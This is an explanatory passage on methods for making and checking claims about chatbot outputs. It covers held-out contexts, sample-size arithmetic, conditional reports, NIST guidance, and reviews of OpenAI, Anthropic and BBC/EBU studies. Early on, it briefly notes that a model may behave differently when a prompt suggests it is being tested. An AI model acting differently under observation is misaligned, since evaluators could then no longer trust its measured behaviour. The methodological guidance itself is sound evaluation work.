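Even an honest tester who gets an idea from reading outputs can't independently test it on the same contexts. According to the International Network, ignoring this is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in adjusting an evaluation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five test questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result. Evaluators shouldn't look at that last set beforehand.

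For a cross-context report, the tester should set aside contexts in the same way. New paraphrases are a weak test if the same language model wrote the old ones. Real conversations are a better test, partly because a model may behave differently when the prompt suggests it is being tested.

The calculation for unanimous samples also works for contexts. If a tester draws 29 new contexts at random from the range and the answer reaches the threshold in all of them, we can be 95% confident that it would reach the threshold in at least 90% of the range. With only a few samples in each context, the answer may have reached the threshold in some of the 29 by luck. A claim that the model always gives a particular answer is easier to test, because one contrary output refutes it.

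### When contexts disagree

For the Trojan War example, "yes, except after the user objects" tells readers more than the pooled 78%.

A conditional report like this is useful only if readers can recognise the condition before they see the answer. "Yes, except when the model is being cautious" fails because the only sign of caution might be the answer itself. The condition also shouldn't be broader than the evidence. The tester tried one objection, a user insisting that the war was pure legend, so the report should describe that specific objection until the tester has tried milder ones. To claim that the objection *caused* the change, the tester also needs a control, such as Huang and Zhang's replays of the same conversation with the objection deleted.

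The effect of a condition can also depend on the sampling settings. In the album study, telling the model that the user was American put *Abbey Road* ahead at temperatures of 0.8 and 2.0. At 1.3, *The Dark Side of the Moon* got 26 of the 50 answers and *Abbey Road* got 23. Garcia-Lorite and Merino had decided to treat albums that close together as competing rather than name a winner. Reporting "*Abbey Road*, if the user is American" would therefore be too simple, because it leaves out the temperature.

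If no recognisable condition separates the contexts, the tester can give the range of rates and some examples from each end.

### Reports on the Trojan War

These reports all describe the invented table of five contexts with 20 samples each. The acceptable ones would also need to state the model version, date and settings, which a single note could give for all of them.

| Unacceptable | Why | Acceptable |
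|---|---|---|
| "The model denies that there was a Trojan War." | It turns one output into a general claim. | "In one run, after a user insisted that the war was pure legend, the model wrote that there was no war." |
| "The model says yes 78% of the time." | The rate isn't true of any context. | "Asked the plain question, the model said yes in 20 of 20 samples." |
| "The model says that the Trojan War happened." | It names no range and leaves out the exception. | "The model said that some real conflict lies behind the legend in 57 of 60 samples, across the plain question, a paraphrase and a Greek translation. After a user insisted that the war was pure legend, it did so in 4 of 20." |
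| "The model believes in the war but hides this from users who disagree." | The answers fit other explanations equally well. | "These answers don't show whether the model believes that there was a war." |

The third acceptable report also corrects the wording of the claim. The tester's class, "Yes, in some form", includes outputs that reject nearly everything in Homer. Readers who see only "the Trojan War happened" may think the model affirmed a ten-year siege over Helen.

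Saying that the model believes there was a war would need a further study. An acceptable report might then say, "A single degree of belief that there was a war predicted the model's answers to 12 other questions about Troy, including some it answered after we made the predictions."

### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. In it, NIST discusses how many times to run each question and tells evaluators to qualify their claims. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University object that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a way to increase precision. They think repetition should be a basic requirement, since only repeated runs can show whether a system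 fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. They also want guidance to state that a single run doesn't establish reliable capability. In their own study of 14 models, they ran each task five times.

NIST's statistical report, summarised in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two claims that evaluators often conflate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all similar questions. A claim about five tested contexts differs in the same way from a claim about contexts in general, and the broader claim again has wider margins of error. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

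NIST also shows that an average score can hide how consistent results are on individual questions. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, but their results were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual fallacy questions.

The International Network recommends running each question several times, recording the number of runs, and reporting standard errors or intervals with every result. Its guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do, and it excludes tests of how models tend to respond and the interpretation of results. A tester can still use its rules on logging and separate test sets, but it has no rule for deciding whether "the model says p" is a fair summary.

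### Three published reports

Two developers and a group of broadcasters published studies in October and November 2025 that make general claims about chatbots' answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores replies to political prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how six models handle requests from opposite sides. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters check answers to questions about the news. The table's wording for this study comes from the EBU's web summary.

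| | OpenAI | Anthropic | BBC/EBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500: 100 topics, each in five political slants | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | 30 shared questions, in 14 languages |
| Repetitions | Not stated | Apparently one reply per prompt in each run | One answer per assistant in each of 23 evaluations |
| Scoring | GPT-5 thinking, from 0 to 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks by two other models | 271 journalists, on five criteria |
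| Published wording | Models are "near-objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts" | Claude Sonnet 4.5 is "more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4" | AI misrepresents news "no matter which language, territory, or AI platform is tested" |
| Report supported | A conditional report about average scores | A comparison of average scores in stated setups | A frequency for a dated set of answers, with rates for each assistant |

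OpenAI's wording is a good example of a conditional report. OpenAI's prompts ranged from a neutral question about the role of the border to one that called immigration an invasion and asked for the army. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and "moderate bias" on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. A single pooled score would have hidden these differences. One reply per prompt would be enough for averages like these, but not to show whether a biased reply to a particular prompt was typical or a fluke.

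OpenAI says it built the evaluation both to train and to test its models. It doesn't say whether it trained on these prompts, so a new set kept out of training would be a stronger test of the claim.

OpenAI also estimates, from a sample of real use, that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. It doesn't give the sample size. Even if none of the sampled responses were biased, the sample would need about 30,000 responses to support that limit with 95% confidence. The figure also covers every kind of response, including recipes and code. If 1% of responses were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how seldom users ask politically slanted questions.

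Anthropic's measure compares a model's replies to paired prompts, such as a request to argue for one party's health policy and a request to argue for the other's. A model scores well if the two replies are equally helpful and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 97%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These scores are weak evidence of which political claims any model asserts, because a persuasive essay that a user requested isn't the model's own position. Only some of the prompts, such as those beginning "would you support", were requests for an opinion.

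Claude ran with the system prompt from Anthropic's chatbot, which tells it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without a system prompt. Anthropic discloses this and notes that system prompts can appreciably affect the scores. A more accurate headline would be "Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its system prompt scored higher than GPT-5 without one." As graders, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 8% of the even-handedness ratings. That is more than the five-point gap between the two models' scores, though such disagreements may partly cancel out. Anthropic also warns that a new run may give results somewhat outside its published margins. It has released the prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can try to refute the comparison.

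The broadcasters' report gives the dates (24 May to 10 June 2025), the product versions and the exact form of the prompt, such as "Use NPR sources where possible. Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists evaluated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. This figure has the same defect as the pooled 78% in the Trojan War example, because it combines products with different rates, and without Gemini it would be about 34%. The report also gives the rate for each product (76% for Gemini, 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity), and these rates support the claim that all four products had significant problems.

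The study's phrase "No matter which language, territory, or AI platform is tested" should be read as covering only the 14 languages and four products in the study. Every prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material, which most users wouldn't do. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from that material but lifted the blocks for the study. A cross-context report about ordinary news questions would need a new test without that instruction and with the blocks in place. The test would also need to use current products, since ChatGPT's default model had already changed by the time the study's report came out.

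The study collected one answer per assistant in each evaluation, so it can't show how often an assistant would repeat a particular mistake. BBC/EBU's companion toolkit lists undue sensitivity to the wording of a prompt as one way assistants fail, but measuring that would take several wordings of each question. The broadcasters left refusals out of the 2,709 responses and reported them separately. Of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17. The broadcasters' quality checks focused on the significant problems that journalists had reported, so the checks were better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors.

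### When one run is enough

All this may seem too much work for someone who only wants to mention what a chatbot told them. Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that repeated runs take time and money, and the International Network leaves open what evaluators with small budgets should do first.

Most people only need an output report, and one run is enough for that. A saved conversation fully supports the report "When I asked ChatGPT on Tuesday, it wrote that there was a war at Troy," but not the broader claim "ChatGPT says that there was a war at Troy."

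A report of a single output can be important on its own. The broadcasters describe a case in which Radio France asked Gemini in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as fact. They give the date, the question and the instruction added to it. Even if that answer was rare, the report shows that the product could give it, and one false answer about health or a conflict can do serious harm.

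Repeating the question in new conversations can support a slightly stronger claim. By the formula for unanimous samples, one answer is compatible with the model answering differently up to 95% of the time. Five matching answers lower that limit to 45%, which is low enough to call the answer the model's usual one in that context.
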